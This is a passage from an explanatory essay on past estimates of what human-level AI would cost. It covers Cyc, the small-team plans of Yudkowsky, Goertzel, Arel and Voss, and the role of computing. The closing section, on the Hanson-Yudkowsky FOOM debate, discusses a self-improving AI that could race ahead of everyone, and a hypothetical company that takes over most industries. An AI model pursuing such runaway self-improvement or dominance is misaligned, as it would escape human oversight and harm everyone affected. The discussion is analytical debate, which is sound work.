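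The Cyc team encoded only a paragraph a day because it had to make meanings precise and supply knowledge that readers take for granted. To enter "Grebes have small wings", the team had to settle what "small" meant, and it found six possibilities, including small for a bird of that size and small compared with the rest of the grebe. Much of the work went into encoding knowledge that articles leave out. Any reader of "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened" infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. Cyc needed to be told that dead people do not feel sad, and it needed rules about fame, rivalry and gossip, to reach the same conclusion.

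The estimate therefore depended on a guess about how soon new articles would stop requiring much more of this hidden knowledge. In 1985 an average new article required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues expected the rate to settle at about one new entry for every ten articles after the first few thousand articles. If it stayed at two dozen per article, the encyclopedia would need some 720,000 such entries. To their credit, they wrote that if they could not represent at least one article of each of some 400 types within a few years, it would be time to rethink the whole project.

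Lenat soon raised the estimate, but accounts of his 1986 figure conflict. One puts it at 350 person-years, and another at a minimum of 1,000 and probably twice that. Both mention 250,000 rules.

By 1989 Lenat thought the Cyc project was going well. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) reported half a million entries and expected 5 million by the middle of 1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. Around then, he expected, it would become cheaper to let Cyc learn from online texts than to keep typing entries in. He also reported that each new fact took less work than the one before, as the plan required. Half joking, he gave 1 September 1994 as the date when machines would learn. A year later, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in *CYC* that the project might be finished within five years.

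Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, wrote that the team had spent a "person-century" and entered about a million general rules by hand. He and his colleagues had thought a million rules would be enough for Cyc to start learning from text in the mid-1990s. They had reached that number roughly on schedule, but Cyc was still "moving toward the transition point". Lenat had high hopes for the next ten years.

The project continued for decades after that. Hiltzik's *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (2001) gives totals for 2001, and Liu's critical history, *Cyc*, gives totals for the project's first forty years.

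| Date | Labour so far | Money so far | Knowledge entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about 100 person-years | not reported | 1 million rules |
| 2001 | 500 person-years | $50 million | 1.4 million assertions |
| After 40 years | 2,000 person-years | $200 million | 30 million rules |

The figures are fairly consistent. Both dollar totals equal $100,000 per person-year. Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc from MCC in the mid-1990s, had 65 staff in 2001, enough to account for the 400 person-years added since 1995. The 1995 total may be too low, since Hiltzik reports that the programming teams sometimes exceeded 100 people. The number of rules is a poor measure of progress, as Lenat pointed out. Cyc listed about a thousand occupations, and a single rule, that people in one occupation rarely work in another, covered a million separate statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

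### What Cyc could do

Cyc was good at catching nonsense in data, such as an employee whose hiring date came before their date of birth, or a person who had apparently paid for dinner in several cities on the same night. When an engineer mentioned anthrax, it asked whether he meant the bacterium, the disease or the heavy metal band. In a Pentagon test in 1998, a dozen or so AI systems had to answer strategic questions from 300 pages of difficult material, and Cyc scored higher than all the others combined, according to Cycorp.

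Cyc did much worse on simple questions that its engineers had not prepared for. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, tried it for two and a half hours, probably in 1994. (Hiltzik's article gives the year as 1984, but the project was just starting then.) Pratt asked whether people can run and how big the Earth is, and Cyc got lost searching its own database. "Cyc didn't know what it knew," he told Hiltzik. Cycorp's programmers later told Pratt they had fixed the fault.

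Contracts, about half of them from government agencies, kept Cycorp in business but also slowed it down. In MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005), Lenat estimated that perhaps half of the funding advanced the real goal, which he thought could easily take another twenty years. Cycorp later began selling Cyc more widely, for work in hospitals and banks. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc found a possible case of insider dealing by inferring, from an old organisational chart, that two people who had sat next to each other must have been acquainted. Cyc was useful and did some real common-sense reasoning, but it never reached the stage of educating itself by reading, and Liu finds no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence.

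### Why the estimate failed

The project used 13 times as much labour as the 1985 plan called for. That ratio overstates the error somewhat, because the planned 150 person-years left out the researchers and the 2,000 actually used include contract work that did little for the main goal. If the higher version of Lenat's 1986 estimate is the right one, he predicted the labour almost exactly. A project can also succeed despite a large overrun. The scientists who estimated the cost of uranium separation in 1941 were too low by a factor of ten or more, but their plants still produced the uranium.

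He was seriously wrong about what the labour would achieve. The team reached the million rules on schedule, but Cyc did not begin to learn for itself, either then or at 30 million rules. Nobody could have discovered this from the calculation of paragraphs per day, because it was based on the assumption that Cyc would begin to learn for itself once it had enough rules.

Critics thought the method itself was at fault. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Hiltzik that he did not believe intelligence rests on vast numbers of facts, and described it as making decisions with imperfect knowledge. Defenders could always answer that Cyc needed more facts. The strongest evidence against that answer came later, from language models. Lenat had justified entering facts by hand with sentences such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", where a reader needs to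 know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. He thought programs could not learn such things from text until somebody had given them a large stock of knowledge by hand. Modern language models handle these sentences after training on text, without any hand-written stock of facts. They needed far more digital text and computing power than anyone had in 1984, so their success doesn't show that Lenat could have used the same method then.

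Cyc is also the closest anyone has come to trying Turing's first method, which called for sixty programmers, and it used two-thirds of the labour he had allowed. In 1989 Lenat also considered the second method, describing a machine that would start with an infant's instincts, live in the real world for years, bump into walls and go to kindergarten. He left that approach to other researchers and continued writing rules.

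## Who said that a small team could do it for a few million dollars, and what happened?

Cyc had cost about $50 million by 2001. Over the next decade, several researchers with quite different methods said they could build a human-level AI for about as much or less. Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel gave totals ranging from about $5 million to $100 million. Peter Voss planned a team of 20 to 30 people but gave no total. Eliezer Yudkowsky first argued that no single project could afford to build one, but within a year he decided that a small private team might manage it.

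None of them had built a human-level AI by December 2026. Goertzel and Voss have kept trying, Arel went into commercial speech software, and Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop anyone from building a machine more intelligent than people.

### Yudkowsky's plan

Yudkowsky was a twenty-year-old, self-taught American programmer when he published *The Plan to Singularity* (2000). He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself repeatedly until it was more intelligent than anyone. He wanted to finish by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He chose 2010 as a deadline, not as the most likely date, because he feared that weapons based on nanotechnology (machinery built molecule by molecule) might destroy humanity first.

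Yudkowsky estimated in the plan that the work could start with about $100,000 and continue for at least three years with $300,000. That would pay for two programmers, one to write a new programming language and Yudkowsky himself to begin the AI. He warned that two full-time programmers were unlikely to reach the goal, and he described what larger sums might do.

| Funding | What Yudkowsky expected from it |
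|---|---|
| $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects with at least two full-time programmers |
| About $10 million | Full development teams and at least a small start on the final AI |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | Enough to reach the goal, perhaps before the deadline |

He also guessed that a couple of dozen staff could probably finish the work if they had unlimited time. But he thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build quickly, so he wanted other people to do most of the work. His institute would publish its code for volunteers to improve, companies would adopt early versions as a programming aid, and an industry would grow up around them. He rejected venture capital partly because investors would probably insist on secrecy, leaving him with ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers. He also repeated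 McCarthy's joke about the Manhattan Project, and hoped that another 0.3 of one (about $10 billion today) would be enough.

In July 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity, and later added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete. He now thought that he understood the problem better and that a private research team might need fewer resources and no industry. In a mailing-list reply of January 2001, he went further and wrote that he had worked out how to build the machine himself on a cluster of ordinary computers.

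One reason was that Yudkowsky had cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Nerve cells fire only about 200 times a second. He reasoned that the brain needs so many cells mainly because they are slow, and that a fast processor could carry out many of the same steps one after another. Another member of the list asked to see the design, the staffing plan and the evidence. Yudkowsky answered that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it. He had not yet written the design down, raised the money or hired anyone.

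The institute stayed tiny for years. *SIAI* (2011), an outside supporter's review of its tax filings from 2002 to 2009, reports that the institute paid Yudkowsky grants for AI research from 2002 to 2005 and had only about $32,000 left at the end of 2004. Larger donations began in 2006. In 2007 three donors gave a total of $323,000, more than Yudkowsky had wanted for his first three years.

By then the institute was spending much of its money on other things, including an annual conference, visiting students, and papers on forecasting and machine ethics. The institute's staff told GiveWell (2011), which evaluates charities, that a team to build an AI was something for the future. Yudkowsky was earning about $80,000 a year and three senior colleagues between $36,000 and $60,000. That August the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) described the organisation as a leader in studying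 the impact of advanced AI.

Lack of money was only part of the reason. Yudkowsky had come to believe that a machine more intelligent than people would not automatically share their values, and that making it safe was harder than making it intelligent. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and worked on the mathematics of that problem. In 2025 Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt. Because no team carried out Yudkowsky's plan, it is poor evidence about what a small team could do.

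### Goertzel's budget for a toddler

Goertzel, an American mathematician, also worked with the Singularity Institute, which paid for some of the early work on his software, OpenCog. OpenCog is a free framework in which programs for reasoning, learning and perception share one large network of knowledge. Goertzel expected the programs to do together what none of them could do alone. He had been refining the design since about 1996.

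In an online argument in 2008, he said that such a project did not need funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He thought it reasonably likely that, with adequate funding, his design could produce a human-level AI in three to ten years. He said $10 million a year for a decade would be "ample" to find out with fair confidence whether the design was good enough. With care and luck, he thought, $1.5 million a year might be enough for a full-speed effort, with "amazing results" in as little as three years. He thought even unpaid volunteers might succeed, though with great difficulty.

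The higher of these two figures, $100 million, is the price of a thorough test, which the design might fail. The lower is $4.5 million over three years, but Goertzel did not say that the amazing results would include human-level intelligence. In a 2009 interview he gave a clearer estimate of an 80% chance of success within ten years at $3 million a year, or $30 million in total.

His most detailed budget followed in 2010, just after he finished drafting a 900-page book on the design. It covered the smallest team he thought could make reasonably fast progress.

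| Work | People |
|---|---|
| AI programming | 10 |
| Making the software run efficiently across many computers | 5 |
| Robotics | 5 |
| Building a virtual world for the AI to live in | 5 |
| System administration, testing, project management and documentation | 5 |
| Coordination and business management | 3 |
| Total | 33 |

Goertzel assumed an average cost of $130,000 a year for each person, including overheads, in an American city cheaper than Silicon Valley. That comes to about $4.3 million a year for the whole team. He rounded this up to $5 million to pay for computers and an office, and assumed five years of work, for a total of $25 million. In Silicon Valley he would have needed about $35 million, while a team in Brazil or China might have needed only $10 million to $13 million.

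The $25 million would have bought what Goertzel called an AGI toddler, a robot or a character in a virtual world with roughly the mind of a small child. At the end of his book, he gives the example that it should respond sensibly when someone asks it to build something surprising out of blocks. He guessed that turning the toddler into a scientist might not take much longer, but gave no cost for that stage.

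Goertzel wrote in 2010 that his answer had hardly changed in five years. His design had not changed much, but the yearly cost he gave had moved between $1.5 million and $10 million in two years, and his target had dropped from human level to that of a toddler. He said openly that the work could take anywhere from three to eight years and that several research problems, each the size of a doctoral thesis, remained to be solved.

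He was confident because he expected each part of the design to work roughly as planned. But a design with many parts can fail even when every part looks promising. If a system needed ten parts to work, and each had a 90% chance of working, the system would have a 35% chance of success.

Rich people Goertzel approached were often interested, but they wanted more confidence that the project would succeed. An AI professor at the local university would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. Goertzel hoped to change their minds with a demonstration as striking as Sputnik, the first satellite, but he needed their money to build it. He expected to have enough money for a handful of full-time staff for two years, along with students at a Chinese university and whatever his company could spare from its contracts. He estimated that he and his colleagues had built about 40% of the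 design, though they had mostly chosen the parts useful to paying customers.

In 2017 SingularityNET, an online marketplace Goertzel had co-founded where people and programs could buy and sell AI services, sold $36 million of digital tokens in about a minute. That was more than he had asked for in 2010, but the buyers were paying for the marketplace, so the sale did not test the 2010 plan. Goertzel's group later began rewriting OpenCog under the name Hyperon and released an early version in 2024, but the group has not built the toddler-like AI. In 2024 Goertzel said that human-level AI might be three to eight years away, compared with the three to ten years he had given in 2008.

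### Arel's estimate

Arel, then an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, estimated in 2009 that about $10 million would be enough to build human-level AI within a decade. He wanted to combine deep learning with reinforcement learning, which few researchers were doing at the time. Deep learning trains many layers of simple units to find patterns in raw data. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions work.

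He never ran the project at that price. He later co-founded Apprente, whose software took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. McDonald's bought the company in 2019.

Of the four men, Arel came closest to naming the methods that later succeeded. Today's leading models are deep networks trained partly by reinforcement learning. Whether or not they count as human-level, they can do far more than OpenCog or Cyc could. But Arel's success in naming the methods does not show that he was right about their cost.

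### Voss's twenty years

Voss had the best chance of showing what a small team could do, because he kept one going in some form for more than twenty years. He is a software entrepreneur who took an earlier company public, and he coined the term AGI with Goertzel and Shane Legg. He founded Adaptive AI in 2001. In *Job*, Dienes (2005) advertised for a chief technical officer to hire and manage up to 20 to 30 engineers and scientists. According to the advertisement, the company had finished its early research and was moving to full-scale development.

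Voss (2006) wrote that no fundamental technology still needed inventing. He was convinced that human-level AI would arrive in less than ten years, and his own company projected three to six, which meant 2009 to 2012. He did not give a cost, but it can be roughly estimated from the size of the team. Between 20 and 30 people working for three to six years is 60 to 180 person-years, which would cost about $8 million to $23 million at Goertzel's $130,000 per person-year.

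Adaptive AI finished its first system in 2008 and began selling it to call centres. Voss found that customers wanted solutions to their own problems, and work on general intelligence more or less stopped, according to Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*. In 2014 he started again with a new company and $4 million for a 30-month project, or $1.6 million a year, close to the $1.5 million that Goertzel had thought might just be enough. The new system also ended up in call centres. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss explains that his team added many hand-written rules to make the system reliable quickly, knowing that this would make it less general.

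After two decades the results were modest. *Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) describes a system called Aigo that could hold a conversation, remember what people told it and answer questions about it. Voss and Jovanović tested it against two of the best language models of the time, giving each system 419 simple statements and then asking 737 questions. For example, they told each system that Tina wants a dog and a cat, then corrected this to say that she only wants a cat.

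| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Aigo | 89% |
| Claude 2 | 35% |
| GPT-4 | under 1% |

The test shows that Aigo was good at absorbing new facts one at a time, something language models were weak at. It is only weak evidence of general intelligence. Voss and Jovanović wrote that an outside party should ideally design tests of this kind, but they ran this one themselves, and it tested the skill their system was built for. GPT-4's score was probably due to a failure of the set-up, since the model could certainly answer simple questions about a short list of facts.

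Their list of remaining work is more informative than the scores. It still included forming abstract concepts, which Voss and Jovanović argue is central to human intelligence, as well as advanced language skills and learning through the senses. Early versions of the system had used vision, sound and touch in a simulated world, but the 2023 version no longer did. These gaps are hard to reconcile with Voss's claim in 2006 that the necessary technology already existed.

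Voss later put the commercial business on hold, removed the hand-written rules and restored the vision. His team now teaches the system in stages, as one would teach a child, and about half the staff design its lessons and tests. In a Boom Room interview online by June 2026, *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, he said the system could reach the level of a college graduate in about 18 months if he found the money to enlarge the team. He also said he could have done it twenty years earlier, though it would have taken "a lot of money".

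### A forum estimate of $1 billion to $100 billion

Some enthusiasts expected it to cost far more. In an online discussion of whether AI researchers understood how hard their problem was, one participant estimated that the technical work would take 5 to 20 years and cost $1 billion to $100 billion. The same person thought a programme like Apollo could do it in about a decade. The participant gave no calculation, so the estimate deserves no more trust than the other guesses. The Manhattan Project's $30 billion falls within its range, which is much closer than the small-team estimates to what AI companies have since spent.

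The same commenter argued that researchers who look closely at human-level AI and see how hard it is tend to move to easier problems, so those who remain include the ones who never saw the difficulty. The lowest estimates would then come from the people most eager to start, even if AI researchers as a whole judged the problem correctly.

An extreme example came a few years later, when a programmer who had studied OpenCog's code claimed that a well-funded project could produce a self-improving AI within five years, and that the right people might do it in a basement in three or four. The programmer said that all the pieces existed and somebody only had to assemble them. Other participants replied that assembling them was the hard part. The programmer thought the plan too dangerous to publish, so nobody could check it.

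| Estimate | Cost | Time | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | $100 million to $1 billion or more | by 2010 | More than human level |
| Voss, 2006 | None given; 20 to 30 staff planned | 3 to 6 years | Human level |
| Goertzel, 2008 | $10 million a year | 10 years | A thorough test of his design |
| Goertzel, 2009 | $3 million a year | 10 years | 80% chance of human level |
| Arel, 2009 | $10 million | 10 years | Human level |
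| Goertzel, 2010 | $25 million | 5 years | Toddler |
| Forum participant | $1 billion to $100 billion | 5 to 20 years | Human level |

### Did anyone get a fair chance?

Defenders of these plans can say, largely correctly, that nobody paid for them. Arel never got his $10 million project, Goertzel never got 33 people to work on OpenCog for five years, and Yudkowsky's institute never assembled a team to build an AI.

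Goertzel had already led a team of the right size at Webmind, where he worked on an earlier version of the same design. Webmind had a 45-person AGI research team at some point between 1998 and 2001. If the team had been that large for three years, it would have put in 135 person-years, not far short of the 165 in his 2010 budget, though the true number is probably lower. Goertzel said that the work taught him valuable lessons, including what not to do, and he could argue that a second attempt would have gone better. But by 2010 a good deal of work had already gone into his design, and he still needed five more years to reach toddler-level AI.

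Voss's record is harder to excuse, because he had at least three periods of development and a budget close to what Goertzel had considered the minimum. He lost years to commercial work, as he says, but the need to earn money was part of the small-team approach. A group without a patient backer has to sell something before the AI is finished. Customers pay for one job done reliably, and the quickest way to provide that is to write rules by hand. The same thing happened to Goertzel's software and to Cyc. A realistic budget for a small team would have to pay for enough years of work that the team could turn such customers away.

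### Can ordinary optimism explain the gap?

People usually underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, but they took 56.

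Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to ignore the details of the plan and look at how similar projects had turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish specialist in large projects, has collected records of more than 16,000 of them. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that information technology projects cost 73% more than planned on average. Of these projects, 18% went over budget by at least 50%, and those went over by an average of 447%. Applying these figures to Goertzel's budget gives the following costs.

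| Assumption | Cost of the $25 million plan |
|---|---|
| Average overrun for an IT project | $43 million |
| Average overrun among the worst 18% | $137 million |
| Ten times the budget | $250 million |

Even the last figure is less than 1% of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money, and a quarter of the $1 billion that Microsoft committed to OpenAI in 2019. If the estimates were too low only because of ordinary optimism, a rich donor could still have paid for human-level AI alone.

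Flyvbjerg's figures probably understate the risk, because they describe work that people already know roughly how to do. A company that orders a new payroll system may pay five times too much, but such systems are known to be possible. Goertzel and Voss did not know whether their methods would work at all. If a method cannot produce general intelligence, spending more money and time on it will not help, as the history of Cyc suggests.

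### What the budgets left out

Each researcher estimated the cost of a single design and left out the cost of other people's failed attempts. This is like estimating the cost of the atomic bomb from the plutonium route alone. A funder in 2010 had no reliable way to choose between Goertzel, Voss, Arel and the many others with their own designs. Backing fifty such teams at $25 million each would have cost $1.25 billion, which is within the forum participant's range.

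The other large omission was computing. Goertzel allowed about $700,000 a year for hardware and offices together, or $3.5 million over five years, because he expected skilled programmers to be the scarce resource. Most progress since then has come from methods that need relatively little hand-written code but a great deal of computing. GPT-3 is not considered an adult-level AI, yet its training run in 2020 cost about $12 million in computing, roughly half of Goertzel's total budget and more than Arel's.

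If the amount of computing a dollar buys grew at its long-run rate of 1.5 times a year, it grew about 86-fold between 2009 and 2020, and GPT-3's training run would have cost roughly $1 billion at 2009 prices. The true rate varies from year to year and between types of chip, so this figure is rough, but it suggests that Arel's entire $10 million would have bought about 1% of the computing GPT-3 needed. He might have found a way to use deep learning and reinforcement learning that needed less computing than the one that later succeeded, but neither he nor anyone else did so within the decade he had allowed.

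## Why might a small team be enough?

Advocates of small teams argued that only a few ideas were missing, that the finished program would be short, and that computers were already fast enough. They also argued that a modest AI could improve itself, and that large teams are bad at writing software. Any of these arguments could be right even though none of the plans of the 2000s succeeded.

The prediction that the program would be short has held up best. The core code of a leading AI model is short enough for one person to write, but training the model takes far more computing than the small teams had planned for.

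### Only a few ideas are missing

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games Doom and Quake, made this argument in a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing, and that each would probably fit on the back of an envelope. He also thought researchers had already published early versions of them and forgotten them, because the computers of the time were too small to make them work. If he is right, and one person can find such an idea as well as a large organisation can, then a small team has a real chance.

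Carmack's education in AI partly supports this. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he recalls asking Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, what to read. Sutskever gave him about 40 papers and said they covered 90% of what mattered. Carmack worked through them and found many of the techniques relatively simple. A small team could therefore learn most of what the large laboratories knew.

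The best reply is that a good idea usually needs many smaller ones before it is useful. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). His example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for thinking. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. He had the key insights decades early, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had seen a demonstration of modern software, because he thought most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

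Language models provide some evidence for both sides. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a fairly simple design that eight researchers published in 2017. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things rather than a few big ones. GPT-4 also used far more computing power.

Carmack said the insights would have to be combined with large numbers of GPUs (the chips that train AI models) and a lot of data. He expected the first result to resemble a toddler with a learning disability, which "an army of engineers", cognitive scientists and education specialists could then develop further. Like Goertzel's $25 million budget, his small-team claim covers building that first system but not most of its later development.

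His company, Keen Technologies, had raised $20 million, but he told Dallas Innovates that his research "might pan out, it probably won't". He thought that even a couple of percent chance was a good bet, because success would be worth trillions of dollars. If the chance is 2% and $20 million is enough for a serious attempt, investors would have to back about fifty such companies, at a total cost of $1 billion, to expect one success.

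### The program is short

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, tried to work out how long the program would have to be. The human genome contains the instructions for growing a brain, so he used its size as a guide to how much design a brain needs. The biologist PZ Myers quotes the calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Length of the human genome | 3 billion base pairs |
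| Information, at 2 binary digits per pair | 6 billion binary digits |
| The same in bytes (8 digits each) | about 800 million bytes |
| After compression, since much of the genome repeats itself | about 50 million bytes |
| Share that describes the brain, taken as half | 25 million bytes |
| Length as a program, at 25 bytes per line | 1 million lines |

Kurzweil's calculation doesn't include a cost, but Turing's working speed gives a rough one. Turing wrote about a thousand binary digits a day, or about five of Kurzweil's lines. At that rate, a million lines would take 800 person-years and cost about $104 million at the $130,000 per person-year that Goertzel assumed.

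Carmack expects a much lower figure, a few tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with 20 to 30 million for the Chrome web browser. At Turing's speed, 30,000 lines would take 24 person-years and cost about $3 million, which a small team could easily afford.

Carmack also appeals to the genome, but his figure does not follow from it. He allows about 40 million bytes for the brain, which would be 1.6 million lines at Kurzweil's rate. His better evidence is the software that already exists. The core code of GPT-3, of the image generator Imagen and of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, runs to thousands of lines each. (This leaves out the general-purpose software underneath, which anyone can use.)

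Myers objected that the genome is not a blueprint of the brain. Genes specify proteins and help control when cells make them, but a brain grows through billions of cells reacting to one another and to their surroundings. He estimated that Kurzweil's method would reduce RHEB, a small protein active in the brain, to about 12 bytes. But nobody can tell what RHEB does from its sequence alone, because its effect depends on how it interacts with other proteins, and biologists had to discover those interactions by experiment.

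Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to read the brain's design from the genome. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that he and Myers agreed that reverse-engineering the brain requires studying the brain itself. Kurzweil also said he had predicted an understanding of the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that his objection had never been about the date. They still disagreed about whether the small size of the genome shows that the brain's design is simple.

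Myers is right that the genome's size is not a firm upper limit. The genome is like a program that runs on a living cell, and it relies heavily on the cell's chemistry. A fair count would add whatever software is needed to replace that chemistry. Kurzweil could answer that most of a cell's chemistry keeps it alive and has nothing to do with thinking, so an AI could do without it. Nobody knows how much of the chemistry matters for thinking. The genome is therefore only weak evidence that a short program is enough, and the short code of existing AI models is better evidence.

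Even a short program can be hard to find. There are 2<sup>200,000,000</sup> different files of 25 million bytes, nearly all of them useless. Software companies routinely write a million lines of code, but it could take decades of research to work out what those lines should be.

### Why short code can still be expensive

An adult brain contains far more information than the genome. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil estimates that describing the brain's connections alone would take a million times as much data. He explains that the genome sets up a process that starts with a lot of randomness, and that the connections then organise themselves as the person encounters the world. The genome is therefore a short program that describes only a brain ready to learn.

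AI models are similar. A few thousand lines of code take up about 100,000 bytes. GPT-3 has 175 billion learned numbers, which at two bytes each take up about 350 billion bytes, more than three million times as much as the code. Training produced those numbers, so nobody had to write them by hand, but it cost about $12 million in computing. Turing's idea for a child machine also combined a short program with a long education.

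In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that AI researchers have repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off. A simpler method eventually overtakes these programs by using far more computing power, either to search through possibilities or to learn from data.

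He gives examples from several fields. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching an enormous number of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, though that program also learned by playing against itself. In a DARPA speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used expert knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.

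Sutton concludes that the contents of a mind are endlessly complex, so programmers should write only the methods for learning them. This keeps the program short, but the methods work well only with a great deal of computing, so most of the money goes to machines rather than programmers' salaries. Even if Kurzweil and Carmack are right about the length of the code, anyone who estimates the cost from that length will badly underestimate it. At Turing's speed, writing GPT-3's few thousand lines would take about three person-years and cost roughly $400,000, about one-thirtieth of what the computing cost.

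Yudkowsky, an advocate of small teams, wrote in his 2000 plan that building a mind would take a tremendous amount of brilliant, original programming. He rejected the idea that "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" would be enough, though this fairly describes how language models work.

Sutton's argument leaves some room for small teams. He says that methods that use more computing win because computing keeps getting cheaper. A small team with the right method could therefore wait for the price to fall. Sutton has since joined Carmack in this kind of attempt, according to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development*. But while a small team waits, a richer laboratory may find the same method and pay for the computing straight away. Carmack has noticed that the big AI companies can usually reproduce one another's results within a month or two.

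### Computers were already fast enough

Goertzel and Arel believed that the hardware of around 2009 was already sufficient for human-level AI. Such claims usually rest on the idea that a computer with as much raw capacity as a brain should be able to think as well as one, given the right program. On this view, once computers reach that capacity, only the programming remains.

An earlier version of this reasoning had already failed. In a 1988 book, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and extrapolated when computers would match it. Yudkowsky pointed out in the 2008 debate that this calculation predicted human-level AI by about then. The supercomputers of 2008 were even larger than Moravec had expected, but no such AI existed. This shows that hardware was not enough by itself, though it may have been powerful enough to run a human-level AI if someone had written the right program.

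Hanson makes a similar point about insects in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He says researchers have at least as much computing power as an insect but, even if they tried, could not yet solve all the small, messy problems that insects solve. He thinks an insect's intelligence consists largely of doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

Carmack compared GPT-3 with the human brain, which has up to 100 trillion connections. He considered GPT-3's learned numbers roughly equivalent to connections, which made the brain about 500 times larger. He thought this estimate of the gap was far too pessimistic, because brains are slow and sloppy and do many things that don't matter for intelligence. If the factor of 500 were right, closing the gap would take about 15 years with computing per dollar growing at its long-run rate, a factor of 1.5 a year.

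These comparisons estimate the computing needed to run a finished mind, and producing one takes much more. Training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while one answer from the model costs very little. A computer powerful enough to run a human-level AI could be thousands of times too weak to create one in a reasonable time.

In the same plan, Yudkowsky suggested why researchers tend to underestimate the hardware they need. The founders of AI worked on small projects with very weak computers, so he was not surprised that they adopted theories of the mind that implied such projects could succeed. The same could be true of Goertzel and Arel, who could not have afforded a supercomputer.

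### The machine will finish the job

If a modest AI could improve itself, a small team would need to pay only for building the first version. In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good returned to his idea of machines that design better machines. He called the first machine to far surpass people at every intellectual activity "the last invention that man need ever make". Yudkowsky wanted his seed AI to start improving itself before it reached human level.

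The saving depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. Suppose the builders improve the AI by one unit, the better AI then adds *k* units by itself, that gain lets it add *k*<sup>2</sup> more, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the total improvement is 1 / (1 − *k*) units.

| Value of *k* | Total improvement | Share the builders have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 unit | all of it |
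| 0.5 | 2 units | half |
| 0.9 | 10 units | a tenth |
| 1 or more | no limit | almost none |

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares an AI improving itself to the first nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the physicists stopped the reaction after 28 minutes. The doubling was this slow because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the reaction had reached 1.0006 without them, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi, who led the experiment, understood the physics well enough to predict when the reaction would sustain itself, but nobody can yet calculate how many further improvements each improvement to an AI would lead to on average.

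Yudkowsky describes what would follow from different values of *k*. If *k* is well below 1, each further gain might take exponentially more computing, and self-improvement would fizzle out. If it is slightly above 1, AI would gradually speed up the whole world economy, a view he attributes to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. If it is far above 1, one AI could race ahead of everyone else. He had called this outcome "FOOM" in 2008, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition, in which it would take weeks or hours instead of years or decades.

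In the 2008 debate, Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that wants millions of dollars to develop tools in secret. Its staff would use the tools to make better tools, until the company could take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Engelbart had hoped to improve his tools in the same way, but they had not made his team radically productive.

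Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains. An AI could improve its own thinking, then use the better thinking to improve it again. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. He also noted that evolution made the human brain only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet this enormously increased what people could do. He inferred that large gains in intelligence do not always require equally large effort.

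Hanson thought the factor of four was far too little evidence for that conclusion. He expected progress to get harder, because people make the easy improvements first. He also compared Yudkowsky's reasoning to a bad business plan, in which the founders can describe how sales could explode but cannot show that this is likely. Yudkowsky agreed that most AI projects would never take off like this, but replied that no general law prevented it, since companies such as Google had taken off.

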